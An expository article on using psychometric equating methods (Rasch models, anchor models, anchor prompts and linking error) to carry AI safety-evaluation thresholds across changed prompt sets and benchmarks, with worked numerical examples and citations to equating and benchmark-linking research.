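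The same approach is more exact when applied to individual prompts. The base model misbehaves on 20% of mild prompts and 60% of pressing ones, so the two types differ in difficulty by 1.79 on the log-odds scale. Under the Rasch model, that gap is the same for every model. A model that scores 25% on set A must then misbehave on 10% of mild prompts and 40% of pressing ones, so it would score 17.5% on set B.

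### When one conversion is not enough

The gap differs from 1.79 for some models. Suppose a *general* method lowers misbehaviour on both types of prompt, and a *specialized* method lowers it only on pressing prompts.

| Model | Mild prompts | Pressing prompts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| General method | 10% | 40% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Specialized method | 20% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |

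Both methods are exactly at the threshold on set A, so each would pass about half the time. With a threshold of 17.6% on 200 prompts from the same population as set B, the general method would still pass about half the time, but the specialized one would pass only about 5% of the time. Raising the threshold to 22.5% would be right for the specialized method but much too lenient for the general one, so no single threshold on set B is equally strict for both.

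*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* (Fisher, 2001) summarizes Dorans and Holland's five requirements for equating two tests. Both tests must measure the same construct, or underlying quality. They must be equally reliable. The conversion from one test to the other must be the exact reverse of the conversion back. It must not matter to a candidate which test they take. The conversion must also hold across different groups of candidates.

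The symmetry requirement rules out an ordinary regression line as an equating formula, because predicting set B's scores from set A's gives a different line from predicting set A's from set B's. Set B is also less reliable than set A because it is shorter. Even if the prompts came from the same universe, a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 28% would score 25% or lower about 7% of the time on 500 prompts and about 19% of the time on 200, so a developer with a slightly unsafe model would prefer the shorter test.

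The two methods in the table violate the last requirement. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) measures this problem as the root-mean-square difference between the conversions for separate groups and the conversion for everyone. If the specialized and general methods represented two equally large groups of models, a 25% threshold would convert to 22.5% for one group, 17.5% for the other and 20% overall, giving a root-mean-square difference of 2.5 points.

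A team that checks only the base model would not notice the problem. In a passage that Fisher quotes, Dorans and Holland warn that when equating is inappropriate, "there is rarely any indication in the data to alert us". Fisher, who advocates Rasch's approach, disagrees and argues that scatterplots and tests of statistical fit can reveal which results are inconsistent. Both are right in the example, because the difference between the two methods is visible in the results for each type of prompt but not in the total scores on set A.

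The requirements are hard to meet when tests have different content. In 1997, the US Congress asked whether a single scale could link the country's state and commercial school tests. A National Research Council committee chaired by Holland concluded that this was not feasible. But Kolen cites two studies in which conversions between versions of the same test were similar for a wide range of groups. A team that expects to need a conversion should therefore build set B with the same mix of prompt types as set A.

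### Anchor models and linking error

Several shared models, called *anchor models*, let the team see how much the conversion varies. Suppose the team ran five models on set A before the leak and can still run them on set B. The table gives their true averages, without sampling noise.

| Anchor model | Mild prompts | Pressing prompts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
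| P | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Q | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| R | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| S | 5% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

*Linear equating* matches the anchor models' standard deviations as well as their means:

$$x_B = \bar{x}_B + \frac{s_B}{s_A}\,(x_A - \bar{x}_A)$$

The anchor models' mean score is 31% on the old set and 23.5% on the new one, with standard deviations of 15.2 and 12.2 points. A threshold of 25% is 6 points below the old mean. Scaling that gap by the ratio of the standard deviations gives a new threshold of 23.5 − 0.804 × 6, or about 18.7%. The anchor models' scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.99, but individual models' new scores still differ from their converted old scores by about two points, and Q's differs by 2.7.

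The choice of anchor models matters as much as their number. If all five had been versions of the base model with the same gap between mild and pressing prompts, they would have followed a smooth curve, and the team would have had no warning about specialized methods. Some should score near the threshold, and the anchors should come from different developers or have had different safety training.

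A team with very few anchor models might borrow information from earlier prompt changes. *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), summarizes a test of this idea by Kim, Livingston and Lewis. They equated two new exam forms using small samples of test-takers, with earlier equatings as additional evidence. With samples of 50 or fewer, the added evidence made the conversion more accurate for a form about as difficult as its predecessor, as the forms in the earlier equatings had been. It made the conversion less accurate for a much harder form. Past conversions are therefore least useful when a team replaces prompts that have become too easy with harder ones.

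The *linking error* is the uncertainty in the conversion itself. If the team has only the base model's scores on 500 and 200 prompts, the standard error of the shift in log-odds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500 \times 0.40 \times 0.60} + \frac{1}{200 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.18$$

This gives the converted threshold of 17.6% a 95% interval from 13.1% to 23.3%, even if the Rasch model is exactly right.

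To judge a method, the team can convert its score on set B back to set A's scale. The second method from the earlier sections misbehaved on 22% of set B, which corresponds to about 30.5% on set A. The interval runs from 23.6% to 38.4%, allowing for the noise in all three scores and the correlation between the two models' results on set B. The method does better than the base model, but the team has not shown that it meets the 25% requirement.

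For a safety requirement, the whole interval should be below 25%. If a method's results correlate at 0.4 with the base model's, it can misbehave on at most 24 of the 200 prompts (12%) and still pass. If models also deviate from the conversion by about two points, as the anchor models did, the limit falls to 22 prompts. A team comparing models over time has no pass mark, so it can report the converted score with its interval.

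Errors also accumulate when a team replaces its prompts repeatedly and links each set only to the one before. After four replacements with independent errors of 0.18, the standard error would be 0.36. A model that appeared to be exactly at the 25% requirement could then have an equivalent rate on set A anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Kolen points out that examiners can equate a new form directly to the original, or link it to two earlier forms and check that the results agree.

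### Benchmarks linked through shared models

Researchers have used shared models to link many AI benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of a single prompt. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so the links depend on models that had taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

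Epoch AI uses a Bayesian version of this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It also publishes curves that convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark. A team could use these curves to carry a threshold from one benchmark to another. The next table, adapted from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes.

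| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A threshold of 59% on WeirdML rises to 72% on ARC-AGI, while a threshold of 39% falls to 25%. Neither subtracting a fixed number of points nor shifting the log-odds by a constant would produce both changes. The slope has to be estimated from several models with different capabilities, because a single base model gives only one point on each curve.

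Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the index, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores close to either end provide little information about the model's position.

The single scale works reasonably well overall. It explained 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A converted threshold would be too easy for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and too hard for them on GeoBench. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch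 Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, tries to account for these differences by giving each model four abilities instead of one.

New benchmarks are particularly hard to link because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. If so, a threshold converted to such a benchmark would be too low, and models that fell short of the original requirement could pass.

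Two indexes built with the same formula can also give different scores. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organization, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results connect the private benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A safety threshold based on one index would need to be converted before anyone could apply it to the other.

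Links between question sets are strongest when every model has answered every question. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had complete results for more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. To save computing time, they divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions and analysed these separately. They then joined the subsets by matching the means and standard deviations of the shared models, as in linear equating.

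Their system uses the resulting scale to choose questions suited to each new model. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions, and the resulting ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by an average of 0.157 on a scale from about −3 to 3. Because models answer different questions, a shared pass mark has to be set on the ability scale rather than as a percentage correct. Few teams that replace a prompt set will have results from thousands of models on both the old and new prompts.

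### Anchor prompts

A team can also link two sets through shared prompts, which is useful when it can't run any one model on both sets. For example, the developer may have withdrawn the base model, but some of set A's prompts may still be safe to use.

In an example from Kolen, one group of people averages 72 on Form 1 and another averages 77 on Form 2. On 20 questions that appear in both forms, the groups get 65% and 75% right. The second group is ten points better on the shared questions but only five points better overall, which suggests that Form 2 is five points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning an oversimplification. If a fuller statistical method estimated that the groups were only four points apart, Form 2 would be one point easier. With shared prompts, the estimated difference in difficulty depends on assumptions about how each group would have done on the form it didn't take.

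The shared prompts should also have the same mix of types as the full set. If three quarters of them were mild, the specialized method would misbehave on 22.5% of them and the general method on 17.5%, although both misbehave on 25% of set A. The team would conclude that the general method was safer and misjudge the difficulty of set B.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combined anchor prompts with anchor models. They tested nine reference models on prompts in four categories: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Each model answered each prompt 40 times. They kept prompts on which at least one model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, and used the Rasch model to estimate each prompt's difficulty on a separate scale for each category.

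An evaluator places a new model on a scale by running it on these anchor prompts while keeping their difficulties fixed. If the prompts are too easy or too hard for the model, a search program writes new ones on which the model succeeds about half the time. The nine reference models then answer the new prompts, which places those prompts on the old scale. A threshold stated as an ability level could therefore stay the same when the prompts change.

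Wang and colleagues assume that the reference models cover the range of abilities that evaluators will want to measure. Their search program extends the range, but it still depends on the old models to calibrate new prompts. Suppose a new model is three log-odds units better than the best reference model. On a prompt where the new model succeeds half the time, that reference model succeeds only about 5% of the time, or twice in 40 attempts. The estimate of the prompt's difficulty would then depend on a handful of successes, so the team would have to add stronger reference models as the models it tests improve.

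Anchor prompts are also useful only if their difficulty stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, checked this for translated questions. They tested 102 models on the MGSM mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. For each language, they used the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks to adjust for that language's overall difficulty. They then looked for individual questions that were still easier or harder than in English.

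On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU questions had changed significantly. The mean shift was 1.14 log-odds units on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Across both tests, this changed the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The problem was worst in Swahili, where 69% of the Global MMLU questions had shifted.

The ranking of models was much more stable. Dhar and colleagues selected questions using results in one language, then used those questions to rank other models in a second language. The median correlation with the full test's ranking was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger models less. Rewording a prompt within one language may also change its difficulty less than translating it does.

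Still, shifts of this size would make a link imprecise. If a team linked two sets through 50 translated prompts whose difficulties varied independently by as much as the MGSM questions did, the standard error of the link would be about 0.20. Near a 25% misbehaviour rate, that is almost four percentage points, before counting noise in the models' answers. The team should keep the text of its anchor prompts unchanged, compare their difficulties on the two occasions, and drop any that shifted much more than the rest.
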